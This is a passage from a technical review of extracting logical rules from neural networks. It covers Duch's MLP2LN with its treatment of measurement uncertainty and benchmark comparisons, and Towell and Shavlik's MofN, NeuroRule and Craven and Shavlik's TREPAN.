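Suppose the rule is "petal length below 2.55 cm", the recorded length is 2.50 cm and s = 0.1 cm. Then β = 2.4/0.1414 = 17.0, and β(2.55 − 2.50) = 0.85. The condition holds with probability of about σ(0.85) = 0.70, close to the exact Gaussian value of 0.69.

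The following table gives the probability of the same condition for other lengths and errors:

| Recorded petal length | s = 0.05 cm | s = 0.1 cm | s = 0.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 cm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2.4 cm | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 2.6 cm | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 3.3 cm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Duch and colleagues suggest raising s to several times the real error to test how close an object lies to a border. The flower with a 1.7 cm petal keeps a probability of 0.95 even at s = 0.5 cm, so its classification is secure. The probability for the flower with a 2.5 cm petal drops to 0.54, a sign that someone should look at its measurements individually.

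### Crisp rules on uncertain inputs

In a fuzzy rule, a membership function gives the degree to which each input value satisfies a condition. *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons* (Duch, 2004) showed that applying a crisp rule to an uncertain input gives the same result as applying a suitable fuzzy rule to an exact one. Duch's example is a cinema that admits people aged 16 or over. The rule is crisp, but the person at the door can only estimate ages. If the estimates have a standard deviation of two years, a customer who looks 17 satisfies the rule with probability 0.70. A fuzzy rule that assigns a membership of 0.70 to an apparent age of 17 gives the same result.

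For an interval from a to b, the membership function is the difference of two logistic functions:

p(a < x < b) ≈ σ(β(x − a)) − σ(β(x − b))

This is the window function of an L-unit, so when s = 0.1 cm, an L-unit with a slope of 17 per centimetre computes the probability that a petal length lies in its interval.

Other assumptions about the error give other soft edges. If the true value is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance Δ of the recorded one, the edge is a straight ramp of width 2Δ. An error with a triangular distribution gives an S-shaped edge made of two parabolas. Many fuzzy systems use triangular membership functions, which would follow from a uniform error exactly as wide as the rule's interval. Duch sees no reason why the two widths should normally match. If the interval is narrower than the error, no recorded value can satisfy the condition completely. With a uniform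 error of up to 0.2 cm either way, the probability that the true value lies in an interval 0.2 cm wide is at most one half.

The assumed measurement error can matter a great deal near a border. If rounding to the nearest 0.1 cm were the only error, a petal recorded as 2.5 cm would be between 2.45 and 2.55 cm long, and the setosa condition would certainly hold. The Gaussian with s = 0.1 cm gives a probability of 0.70 for the same flower because it assumes a much larger error.

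In the journal version of the paper, Duch (2005) argues that keeping the uncertainty in the inputs makes a system easier to understand. The user still reads "petal length below 2.55 cm" and can discuss the measurement accuracy separately.

### Several conditions and overlapping rules

For a rule with several conditions joined by AND, Duch and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the conditions. One of Duch's examples uses the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a test that condenses the answers to 550 questions into 14 scales. One person's results met all five conditions of a rule, but two of those results were so close to the ends of their intervals that only 56.4% and 66.7% of their bell curves lay inside. The product gives the rule a probability of about 38%, whereas the crisp rule counts as fully satisfied.

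Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent. Duch and colleagues acknowledge that measurements usually are not independent, but expect a simple rule to contain no strongly dependent pair. Strictly, only the measurement errors must be independent, because each bell curve is already centred on the recorded value. Petal length and width can be strongly correlated across flowers while the ruler's errors on them are unrelated. Two psychological scales that share questions are more of a problem, because one careless answer changes both scores. The probability of satisfying both borderline conditions could be anywhere from 23% to 56%, depending on how the errors are related.

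Rules for the same class may also overlap, and adding their probabilities would then count the overlap twice. For two rules the correct formula is

P(R₁ or R₂) = P(R₁) + P(R₂) − P(R₁ and R₂)

The virginica rules are "petal length above 4.95 cm" and "petal width above 1.65 cm", with s = 0.1 cm for both measurements. A flower with a petal 5.0 cm long and 1.7 cm wide satisfies each rule with probability 0.70. These probabilities add up to 1.40, which is impossible for a probability. Subtracting the overlap, 0.70 · 0.70 = 0.49, gives a probability of 0.91 that the flower satisfies at least one rule.

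With three rules, subtracting the three pairwise overlaps removes the region common to all of them once too often, so it has to be added back. The general inclusion-exclusion formula continues in this way:

P(C) = Σ (−1)^(m+1) P(all m rules hold)

where the sum runs over every non-empty selection of rules for class C, and m is the number of rules in the selection. Ten rules give 1,023 terms. When two rules restrict the same measurement, the overlap requires the intersection of their intervals. Multiplying the two rules' probabilities would count the same error twice.

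Simulation can estimate the probabilities without these formulas. A program draws many possible versions of the object from the Gaussians, applies the crisp rules to each and counts how often each class results. With 1,000 draws, an estimated probability of 0.70 is accurate to about 0.015. The method works for any classifier, including one whose inner workings are unknown, but it is slow when there are many measurements and gives no convenient gradient.

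### Optimising with gradients again

Since the probabilities change smoothly with the thresholds, gradient methods become usable again. Duch and colleagues minimise

E = ½ Σ_X Σ_i (p(C_i | X) − y_i)²

where X runs over the objects and i over the classes, and y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They can also put the probabilities into the earlier formula with γ, in place of the whole-number counts.

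The softened cost can distinguish between thresholds that make the same number of errors. With s = 0.1 cm and a threshold of 1.75 cm, the setosa with a 1.7 cm petal is classified correctly with a probability of only 0.70 and adds 0.09 to the cost. With a threshold of 2.5 cm, it adds almost nothing. Minimising this cost moves the threshold away from the nearest flowers on both sides, which removes the brittleness.

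When s is small, the gradients vanish again, as they do with steep slopes, so optimisation at this stage can refine thresholds that are already nearly right but may fail to correct one that is far off.

If the true measurement error is unknown, s can be treated as an adjustable parameter. The simplest version sets s to the same percentage of each measurement's range, so only one number needs fitting. Duch did this with rules for about 1,600 women's results on the personality test, which psychologists had sorted into 27 classes. Rules from the decision-tree program C4.5 agreed with the psychologists in 93.0% of cases, and assuming an error of about 1% of the range raised this by roughly one percentage point. For rules from another neural network, assuming errors of 1.1 to 1.5% raised agreement by 2.5 points from 95%. These figures appear to come from the same cases used to choose s, so the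 gain on new people could be smaller.

### What the probabilities mean

The probability calculated this way is how often the rules would give this class if the measurements contained errors of the assumed size. Duch notes that it comes from the classifier and not directly from the data. The petal 5.0 cm long and 1.7 cm wide belongs to a real versicolor flower in the Iris data, yet the calculated probability for virginica is 0.91. This means that remeasuring the flower would probably not change the rules' answer, not that 91% of such flowers are virginicas.

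As the measurement error s grows, the recorded length carries less information about the species, so a sensible probability for setosa should approach its share of the sample, one third. But the probability that the petal is below 2.55 cm approaches one half. According to Duch, most classifiers, including decision trees and multilayer perceptrons, have this defect.

Softening also cannot repair a rule that lacks information. Duch examined data on the activity of 7,129 genes to distinguish two forms of leukaemia. A threshold on a single gene classified all 38 training samples and 31 of 34 test samples correctly. No assumption about measurement error reduced the number of test errors below three. With a symmetric error, this is because the more probable class still changes exactly at the threshold.

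Another classifier, using ten genes, misclassified one patient's test sample. Duch generated 1,000 variants of the sample with an input error of 5%, and the classifier assigned every one to the wrong class, so by this measure its answer was completely certain. Duch suspected an incorrect diagnosis or a rare subtype of the disease.

The probabilities also differ from the confidence of the network that produced the rules. That network had graded outputs during training, but MLP2LN removed them by making the slopes extremely steep, and the new slopes depend only on s. Conversely, Duch proposes reading any multilayer perceptron as a logical network whose input errors are inversely proportional to the size of its incoming weights. For a neuron with a weight of 1 on petal length, the formula β = 1.7/s implies an error of 1.7 cm at β = 1, 0.57 cm at β = 3 and 0.00017 cm at β = 10,000. None of these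 is a realistic error for a ruler marked in millimetres. Measuring the original network's confidence requires recording its outputs before the slopes rise.

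## Results on benchmark data

The published results for MLP2LN come from about a dozen public datasets that researchers used to compare classifiers in the 1980s and 1990s. All of them are small, and the largest has 8,124 rows.

Accuracy figures depend on how they are measured. Reclassification accuracy is the share of correct answers on the same data that produced the rules, so rules that fit accidents of the sample score well on it. Cross-validation holds back each part of the data in turn, derives rules from the rest, and tests them on the part held back. In leave-one-out, each part is a single object. A separate test set gives the most convincing figure, as long as nobody uses it to choose the rules. Duch and colleagues often give only reclassification accuracy because, they explain, cross-validation produces different rules for each split and leaves no single set to print. They expect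 the simplest rules to score nearly the same by either method.

### Iris

The Iris rules with one threshold on petal length and one on petal width make six errors on the 150 flowers. This count confirms the 96.0% accuracy reported in the group's 2001 paper. Two versicolors with petals 1.7 and 1.8 cm wide are classified as virginicas, and four virginicas with petals 1.4 to 1.6 cm wide are classified as versicolors. All four of these virginicas have petals at least 5.0 cm long, so adding "or petal length above 4.95 cm" to the virginica rule corrects them, but it also misclassifies one versicolor with a 5.1 cm petal. That leaves the three errors mentioned in the 2000 paper.

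| Condition for virginica | Errors | Reclassification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| petal length above 4.8 cm | 7 | 95.3% |
| petal width above 1.65 cm | 6 | 96.0% |
| petal length above 4.95 cm OR petal width above 1.65 cm | 3 | 98.0% |

In each case a short petal means setosa, and versicolor is what remains.

By 1990, PVM, a program by Sholom Weiss and Ioannis Kapouleas that searches directly for short rules, had already found rules that divide the flowers in the same way as the most accurate of these three sets, using thresholds of 4.9 and 1.6 cm. *Logical rules extracted from data* gives two estimates of the accuracy of PVM's rules on new flowers, 98% from leave-one-out and about 96% from cross-validation. Most of the other methods in its comparison score between 95.7% and 98%, a difference of only three or four flowers, so the Iris results can't be used to rank these methods.

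### Mushrooms

The mushroom data describe 4,208 edible and 3,916 poisonous specimens by 22 attributes, all of them categories such as colour or smell. The specimens are hypothetical, compiled from a field guide's descriptions of 23 species, which helps to explain why error-free rules exist at all. A mushroom is poisonous if it satisfies any of four rules:

| Rule for poisonous mushrooms | Errors left |
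|---|---|
| the smell is not almond, anise or none | 120 |
| the spore print is green | 48 |
| there is no smell, the stalk is scaly below the ring, and its colour above the ring is not brown | 8 |
| the mushroom grows among leaves and has a white cap | 0 |

At each stage, the only errors are poisonous mushrooms that the rules so far classify as edible. The smell rule alone is 98.5% accurate but misses 3% of the poisonous mushrooms. Adding the second rule raises accuracy to 99.4%, but 48 of the 4,256 mushrooms classified as edible, about one in ninety, are still poisonous.

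The rules on smell and spore colour are stable, since the group reports that they appear even when training uses only a tenth of the data. The choice of attributes for the final 48 mushrooms is partly arbitrary, because other rules can replace the remaining two. For example, "the population is clustered and the cap is white" works as well as the last rule.

The next table compares the results of the complete set with those of other methods. RULENEG, REAL, DEDEC and TREX also derive rules from neural networks. C4.5 builds decision trees, and SSV is the group's own decision tree, named after its separability criterion.

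| Method | Rules | Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULENEG | 300 | 8,087 | 91.0% |
| REAL | 155 | 6,603 | 98.0% |
| DEDEC | 26 | 26 | 99.8% |
| C4.5 | 3 | 3 | 99.8% |
| TREX (fuzzy rules) | 3 | 13 | 100% |
| Ishikawa's successive regularisation | 3 | 24 | 100% |
| C-MLP2LN | 4 | 9 | 100% |
| SSV | 4 | 9 | 100% |

The contrast between 8,087 conditions and nine is less informative than it looks. RULENEG and REAL describe networks that were not simplified during training, which is harder than describing the mushrooms. The counts also depend on notation. "Not almond, anise or none" counts as three conditions, but listing the six other smells instead would raise the total from nine to twelve. It is also unclear which method produced the worst result, the 300 rules, because *Logical rules extracted from data* credits them to BRAINNE, while another comparison by the same group credits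 them to RULENEG.

Ishikawa's method and SSV are fairer comparisons because they are also designed to find a simple description of the data. C-MLP2LN needs far fewer conditions than Ishikawa's method to reach perfect accuracy, but both need four conditions to reach 99.4%. SSV matches C-MLP2LN throughout and uses five attributes instead of six.

### The Monk problems

The three Monk problems are artificial tests from 1991. They describe imaginary robots by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour, with two to four possible values each, which gives 432 different robots. In each problem, a hidden rule determines which robots belong to the class. The training sets contain 124, 169 and 122 robots, and the test set contains all 432, including those used for training.

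C-MLP2LN reached 100% on all three test sets:

| Method | Monk 1 | Monk 2 | Monk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MLP2LN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary perceptron | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Perceptron with regularisation | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| SSV | 100% | 80.6% | 97.2% |
| ID3, an early decision tree | 98.6% | 67.9% | 94.4% |

In Monk 3, about six of the 122 training examples are deliberately mislabeled. Rules that reach 100% on the test set must contradict these labels, so their accuracy on the training data is about 95%. This is good evidence that pruning prevented the network from learning the noise. The evidence would be stronger if the hidden rules had not been public before the experiments. The group's 1997 procedure also used test data to decide when to stop adding rules. If the group did the same here, the test was not fully independent.

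The extracted rules are correct but long. The following table compares them with direct translations of the hidden rules into IF-THEN form, counting "is not" as one condition:

| Hidden rule | Direct translation | C-MLP2LN |
|---|---|---|
| Monk 1: head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red | 4 rules, 7 conditions | 4 rules and 2 exceptions, 14 conditions |
| Monk 2: exactly two of the six features have their first value | 15 rules, 90 conditions | 16 rules and 8 exceptions, 132 conditions |
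| Monk 3: the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue, or the robot holds a sword and the jacket is green | 2 rules, 4 conditions | 3 rules and 4 exceptions, 33 conditions |

Monk 2 is expensive in any set of AND rules because such rules cannot count. There are 15 ways to choose two features out of six, and each needs its own rule. The rule for head and body, for example, says that both have their first value and that the other four features do not. None of these six conditions can go. Without one of the four negative conditions, the rule would accept a robot with three first values, and without one of the two positive conditions it would accept a robot with only one. No two of the 15 rules can merge either. For "exactly k of n features", the direct translation takes

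n! / (k!(n − k)!) rules with n conditions each

so "exactly four of twelve" already needs 495 rules with 5,940 conditions in all.

A network can easily test whether exactly two of six features have their first values. If each input is 1 when a feature has its first value and 0 otherwise, a neuron with six weights of +1 and a threshold of 1.5 is active when at least two inputs are 1. A second neuron with the same weights and a threshold of 2.5 is active when at least three inputs are 1. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 1 only when exactly two inputs are 1. MLP2LN allows all of these weights, yet the group had to train four neurons together on this problem and obtained a longer description than the direct translation. A reader who accepts statements such as "at least two of six" could describe the two-neuron network in one sentence.

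Decision trees find Monk 2 hard for the same reason, since each path through a tree is an AND of conditions. The network does better here largely because it can count how many conditions are met. Only 142 of the 432 robots belong to the class, so always answering "no" scores 67.1%, almost as much as ID3.

### Hypothyroidism

The hypothyroid data are the strongest real-world test in the collection because they have a large separate test set. They contain 3,772 patients for training and 3,428 for testing. The task is to distinguish primary hypothyroidism, in which the thyroid gland produces too little hormone, from a compensated form and from normal function. Two blood values matter most. TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid and rises when the gland is underactive, and FTI is an index of the thyroid hormone available in the blood. In the units of the dataset, the network's first rules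 were:

- IF TSH > 6.1 AND FTI < 65 THEN primary hypothyroidism
- IF TSH > 6 AND FTI > 64 AND total thyroxine < 149 AND the patient takes no thyroxine AND has had no thyroid surgery THEN compensated hypothyroidism
- ELSE normal

The rules classify 99.0% of the test patients correctly, with about 34 errors. Duch and colleagues reduced the errors to 22, for an accuracy of 99.36%, by adjusting the intervals and splitting the first rule in two. Classifying every patient as normal would produce 250 errors and still score 92.7%. A standard perceptron scored 98.5%, with about 51 errors, roughly 30 more than the adjusted rules. That difference is too large to attribute to chance in a test set of this size.

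The group infers that classifying the data accurately requires sharp decision borders. Doctors probably assigned the patients to classes by fixed limits on the test results, and a perceptron reproduces such limits poorly unless its weights or slopes are very large. CART, a decision-tree program that also draws sharp borders, makes 22 errors as well, which fits this explanation. But the rules differ from the perceptron in more than sharpness, since the group had also pruned them and adjusted their thresholds separately. Varying only the slope would better isolate the effect of sharpness.

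The 2001 paper adds that the sharp division into classes may itself be an artefact. If so, the rules reproduce the convention people used to label the patients. That convention is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the disease begins abruptly at a TSH of 6.

Adjusting the intervals also created a gap that accuracy does not reveal. The final rules for primary hypothyroidism are:

- TSH ≥ 30.48 AND FTI < 64.27
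- 6.02 ≤ TSH < 29.53 AND FTI < 64.27 AND T3 < 23.22

where T3 is another thyroid hormone. Consider a patient with an FTI of 60 and a T3 of 20. With a TSH of 29 or 31, this patient has primary hypothyroidism according to the rules. With a TSH of 30, neither rule applies, and the ELSE condition gives "normal". The network's original rule would have given the same diagnosis in all three cases. The ELSE condition made no errors on the training set, so no training patient with the disease can have fallen into the gap, and the cost function had no reason to close it. A doctor reading the rules could notice the problem at once, which is an argument for readable rules but also a warning against using them unread.

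### Hepatobiliary disorders

Duch and colleagues also report a clear failure. A Tokyo hospital supplied the records of 536 patients who had alcoholic liver damage, liver cancer, cirrhosis or gallstones. Each record gives the patient's sex and the results of nine biochemical tests. C-MLP2LN produced 49 crisp rules from the 373 training patients, an average of fewer than eight patients per rule. The rules correctly classify 83.5% of the training patients but only 63.2% (103) of the 163 test patients. Adjusting the intervals made little difference.

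| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| C-MLP2LN, 49 crisp rules | 63.2% |
| Fuzzy perceptrons of Mitra and colleagues | 33% to 66.3% |
| Fuzzy rules from the group's FSM network | 75.6% to 75.8% |
| Weighted nearest neighbour | 82.8% |

The nearest-neighbour method gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar training patient, weighting some tests more than others. It classifies 135 test patients correctly, 32 more than the crisp rules do. The data therefore contain much more usable information than the rules capture, and noise alone cannot explain the rules' poor results. Duch and colleagues conclude that the decision borders are too complex for logical rules. FSM, which uses softer borders, recovers more than half of the 32-patient difference, but the nearest-neighbour method is still the most accurate.

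The earlier study of these data used a fuzzy neural network. During training, the network's accuracy on the training set rose to 100%, while its test accuracy varied between less than 60% and 75.5%. The two were uncorrelated, so the training data could not be used to decide when to stop. Reporting only the peak of 75.5% would be misleading, because choosing it requires the test set.

### Rules that fit noise

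The Ljubljana breast cancer data cover 286 patients, of whom 85 had a recurrence. Predicting "no recurrence" for everyone is right in 70.3% of cases. A single rule from C-MLP2LN predicts a recurrence if the cancer has spread to more than two lymph nodes and the tumour has the highest grade of malignancy. Its accuracy is just over 77% in cross-validation, or about 19 more correct predictions than always predicting "no recurrence". PVM found almost the same rule, but requiring only one or more affected nodes, and scored 77.1% on a separate test set.

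With weaker regularisation, C-MLP2LN produced two more complicated rules with a reclassification accuracy of 78%:

- the tumour is of the highest grade AND in the left breast AND has broken through the capsule of a lymph node
- (the tumour is of the highest grade OR in the left breast) AND more than two nodes are involved AND the patient is not between 50 and 59

The gain is about three patients. It is hard to see why cancer in the left breast should be more likely to return, or why patients in their fifties should be an exception. Duch and colleagues found that more accurate rules did not improve results in cross-validation, and they doubt that the data contain more knowledge than the simple rule on nodes and malignancy. Some learning programs of the 1980s scored only 66% to 72% on this problem, which is little better, or even worse, than always giving the same answer.

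On records of 155 hepatitis patients, one C-MLP2LN rule reaches a reclassification accuracy of 96.1%, compared with 88.4% for another set of two rules. The more accurate rule uses prothrombin time, a measure of blood clotting, which is missing for 67 of the patients. *Logical rules extracted from data* includes a warning that the rule's accuracy therefore depends on how the program treats missing values.

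### The network and the decision tree

Duch and colleagues gave the handling of continuous measurements as the main reason for preferring a network to a decision tree. The published comparisons offer little support for this:

| Data | Measured by | C-MLP2LN | Trees and rule search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | reclassification | 98.0% | SSV 98.0%, PVM 98.0% |
| Diabetes | reclassification | 75.0% | SSV 76.2% |
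| Appendicitis | leave-one-out | 89.6% | PVM 89.6%, CART and C4.5 84.9% |
| Hypothyroid | separate test set | 99.36% | CART 99.36%, PVM 99.33% |

All four datasets contain continuous measurements, and in each case a method without a neural network does as well or better. According to Duch and colleagues, C4.5 does slightly better than the network's rules on the hypothyroid test set. On appendicitis, the network classifies five more of the 106 patients correctly than the two decision trees do. But PVM's rule, "MNEA > 6600 OR MBAP > 11", is almost the same as the network's, which has thresholds of 6650 and 12.

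The choice of method made little difference on the diabetes data, which cover 768 women. C-MLP2LN combined a blood sugar threshold with a limit on body mass index and classified 75.0% of the women correctly. SSV used only a blood sugar threshold and classified 74.9% correctly, one patient fewer. SSV's single rule identifies fewer than half of the women with diabetes, which is hard to see from the overall accuracy because 65% of the women are healthy.

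MLP2LN most clearly outperforms SSV on Monk 2 and Monk 3, which have no continuous inputs, so these results can't show whether it places thresholds better. The network may place them farther from the data than a tree does, as it did for setosa, and this could make its rules more reliable on new cases. Showing that would require test data on which the different thresholds change the result.

Duch and colleagues' largest comparison uses the NASA shuttle data, which have 43,500 training cases and 14,500 test cases. They recommend these data, along with the hypothyroid data, for comparing accuracy. Their results on the shuttle data come from FSM and SSV, not MLP2LN. SSV's 32 rules make no errors on the training set and one on the test set.

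### In-sample figures and missing replications

The Wisconsin breast cancer data show how reclassification accuracy can overstate a method's performance. They describe 699 tumours by nine cell properties, each graded from 1 to 10. A single C-MLP2LN rule classifies a tumour as benign if its uniformity of cell size is graded 1 or 2. This rule is correct in 92.4% of cases and detects 229 of the 241 malignant tumours. Five optimised rules raise the accuracy to 99.0%. *Logical rules extracted from data* puts this figure at the top of a list that includes C4.5 at 96.0%. But the 99.0% is a reclassification accuracy, and the best methods in the group's cross-validation results for these data reach only about 97%. The group estimates that reclassification adds about one percentage point here. The difference is larger for the Cleveland heart disease data, where the reclassification accuracy is 85.5%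 and the tentative estimate for new patients is 82.5%.

The five optimised breast cancer rules also seem to be printed with their classes swapped. They require mostly low grades for a malignant classification, whereas the single rule associates low grades with benign tumours. Using the five rules as printed would probably misclassify most of the tumours.

The Toruń group trained the networks itself, chose the penalty strengths and decided when to stop, but it took many of the scores for other methods from other publications, so the conditions differ between methods. On the Ljubljana data, for instance, PVM's score comes from a single split of the patients into training and test sets, while C-MLP2LN's comes from cross-validation. The group also had several solutions to choose from, and describes its mushroom rules as the simplest found so far.

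No independent group appears to have published a rerun of MLP2LN on these datasets. The data are public, so anyone can easily check the published rules by counting their errors, such as the six misclassified irises, but this doesn't test the training method. To do that, another group would have to train the network many times from different random weights, choosing the penalty strengths without the test data, and record how often it produces rules as short and accurate as the published ones.

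## Rule extraction from ordinary trained networks

MLP2LN simplifies a network before extracting rules from it, so the rules describe the simplified network and not necessarily the original. To understand a network already in use, one needs a method that leaves it unchanged or nearly unchanged. The main criterion for such a method is fidelity, which means that the rules should give the same answers as the network, even where the network is wrong.

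*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) defines the two main families of methods by what they use. Decompositional methods use the network's weights, typically finding rules for single units and combining them into rules for the whole network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its outputs. BIO-RE, a simple pedagogical method, reduces all inputs and outputs to true or false and derives rules from the resulting pairs. According to *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), BIO-RE works on any kind of network. But n binary inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, and reducing a measurement such as petal length to one true-or-false value loses most of its information.

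### The size of the search

A decompositional method usually looks for conjunctions that are enough to activate a unit, whatever the values of its other inputs. To test a conjunction, the program adds up the weights of the inputs that must be true, assumes the least favourable value for every input the conjunction does not mention, and compares the sum with the threshold. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit with equal weights on three inputs, B, C and D, and the opposite weight on a fourth, E. Suppose the weights are +1 and −1 and the threshold is 1.5. "B AND C" is not enough, because the sum is only 1 when D is false and E is true. "B AND C AND NOT E" is enough, because the sum is always at least 2.

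The difficulty is the number of possible conjunctions. Each input can appear in a conjunction as true, appear as false, or be absent, which makes 3ⁿ possibilities for n inputs, or about 3.5 billion for n = 20. Knowing the signs of the weights reduces this to 2ⁿ, or about 1 million for n = 20. An input with a positive weight can only help activate the unit when it is true, and one with a negative weight only when it is false, so each input either appears in that one form or is absent.

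Towell and Shavlik call their version of this search SUBSET. It stops after finding a set number of rules for each unit, but on two DNA sequence problems it still produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions. An earlier program by Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and produced more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs. AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) describes a faster search that first sorts the weights by size, but only for a network designed for the purpose.

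A faster search cannot help when the extracted rule set is long. For example, "at least five of ten conditions" takes 252 conjunctions to express, and a shorter description requires a different form of rule.

### Grouping weights into M-of-N rules

SUBSET finds four rules for the unit with inputs B, C, D and E. Towell and Shavlik noticed that a single M-of-N rule can replace them: "at least three of B, C, D and NOT E". Their MofN algorithm looks for such rules directly. It relies on the fact that inputs with the same weight are interchangeable, as they are in a finished MLP2LN network. MLP2LN makes the weights equal during training, whereas MofN does so afterwards:

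1. Group the incoming weights of each unit by repeatedly merging the two closest groups, until no two groups are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete the groups that can never change whether the unit is active, and those that make no difference for any training example.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds by backpropagation, with a slope of at least 5.
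5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Remove the weights from a rule if no more than five M-of-N rules can replace it.

One of Towell and Shavlik's examples has seven inputs. The first two steps group them into three heavy inputs, each with a weight of 6.1, and four light inputs, each with a weight of 1.1. The light inputs add at most 4.4, so one heavy input and all four light ones reach 10.5, while two heavy inputs alone reach 12.2. For any threshold between these two sums, the light inputs don't affect the result, and the rule is "at least two of the three heavy inputs".

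Another example shows the last step. A unit is active when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

Three rules without weights express the same condition: at least two of B, C, D and E; one of those four and two of X, Y and Z; or all of X, Y and Z. Expressing it in plain conjunctions would take 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules.

MofN handles soft units by assuming their outputs are close to 0 or 1. The steeper slope in step 4 makes this assumption more accurate, but the rules then describe a slightly altered network. The method also assumes that each hidden unit has a known meaning. Towell and Shavlik's networks start from rules written by experts, with one unit for almost every rule, and training then corrects the weights. If training does not change a unit's meaning much, the extracted rule can keep the original name.

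Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two tasks, recognising promoters and finding splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts unneeded pieces out of a gene's message. For promoters, MofN reduced a network with about 3,000 connections to nine rules, which they call "somewhat murky". The next table shows how often the rules and the networks agreed on the training examples.

| Task and method | All examples | Network correct | Network wrong |
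|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The 99% must be slightly too high, since an average cannot exceed both of the values it combines. The MofN rules rarely repeat the network's mistakes, and overall fidelity is high mainly because the networks make few mistakes on these examples. The rules therefore do little to explain why the network errs, but they describe the data well. On new examples they were about as accurate as the networks, and slightly more accurate for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik think that averaging and deleting weights removes some of the overfitting.

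The algorithm also handles counting, which made the second Monk problem so demanding for C-MLP2LN. Whenever the network learned that problem, MofN recovered the short form of the hidden rule, "at least two of the six and not at least three". But each network started from a damaged version of the correct rule, and with seven of the fifteen versions the network failed to learn even the training data. The method's main limitation is that it needs a network that starts out readable. In an ordinary network with random initial weights, the hidden units have no names and the weights may not form groups.

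### Clustering the outputs of hidden units

Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu developed a method for pruned networks that does not assume binary hidden units. *NeuroRule* (2017), a reissue of a 1995 conference paper, applies it to a network with seven inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. Pruning left only 17 connections, and the network correctly classified 96.3% of its 1,000 training examples. *NeuroRule* reports that the network was still very difficult to describe in words.

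They solve this by grouping the outputs of each hidden unit instead of its weights. The program records the outputs for all training examples, merges values that lie close together, and replaces each value with the average of its group. If the network's accuracy drops too far, the program repeats the grouping with narrower groups. Each hidden unit then has only a few possible values, so the program can list every combination and the class it produces. Three units with three values each give 27 combinations. The program then finds the inputs that lead to each value and substitutes these conditions into the rules for the classes.

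This avoids the error described earlier, in which hidden outputs of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.05 fall just short of a threshold of 1.5 although two of the three count as true. If the outputs are always close to 0.05 or 0.7, listing the combinations gives the correct rule, that all three units must be near 0.7.

The groups depend on the training examples, so a new object can produce an output, such as 0.4, that belongs to neither group. The rules may then disagree with the network. Pruning is still necessary, because finding the inputs that produce each value again requires a search over combinations.

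### Growing a decision tree from queries

TREPAN, a pedagogical method, avoids the question of soft units by never looking at them. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treat the network as a teacher that can classify any object on request. The program builds a decision tree that imitates these answers:

1. Replace the class of every training example with the network's answer.
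2. Choose the node of the tree where further splitting promises the largest gain in fidelity.
3. Collect at least 1,000 examples for this node, inventing new ones and asking the network for their classes if the training data do not supply enough.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the classes, then try to extend it to an M-of-N condition.
5. Split the node and test whether each branch contains practically only one class. If it does, stop there.
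6. Repeat from step 2 until the tree reaches its size limit.

Step 2 ranks the nodes by

f = (share of objects that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node)

A node that 10% of objects reach, with a fidelity of 50%, scores 0.05, so it comes before one that 40% reach with a fidelity of 90%, which scores 0.04. An ordinary decision tree has fewer examples for each split as it grows, so its lower splits are often unreliable, whereas TREPAN can always obtain more examples.

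The same queries determine when a branch is finished. Craven and Shavlik require 95% confidence that at least 95% of the objects in a branch belong to one class. If the network gives the same answer every time, about 59 queries are enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. A finished branch may still contain a few percent of objects that the network classifies differently.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, with at most 15 splits per tree. The chance-agreement column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the fidelity expected if the tree and the network made their errors independently.

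| Data | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Chance agreement | Splits, TREPAN | Splits, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 71.9% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 84.4% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

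For heart disease and votes, the trees reproduce much of the network's particular behavior. For promoters, a fidelity of 85.7% is only five points above chance agreement, so the tree is mostly another reasonable classifier for the same task. Fidelity is hard to judge without such a baseline. Unlike Towell and Shavlik, Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on test examples, which is a stricter measure.

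TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, and the difference was significant on all the datasets except promoters. A network can thus be useful even if the final result is a decision tree.

A weakness of TREPAN is that it generates artificial examples by drawing each input's value separately from that input's distribution in the training data, which ignores the relations between inputs. On the Iris data, a third of the petal lengths and, independently, a third of the petal widths would come from setosas. About four in nine of the initial queries would therefore combine a setosa value with one from another species. The data contain no such flowers, yet part of the tree would describe the network's answers to these queries.

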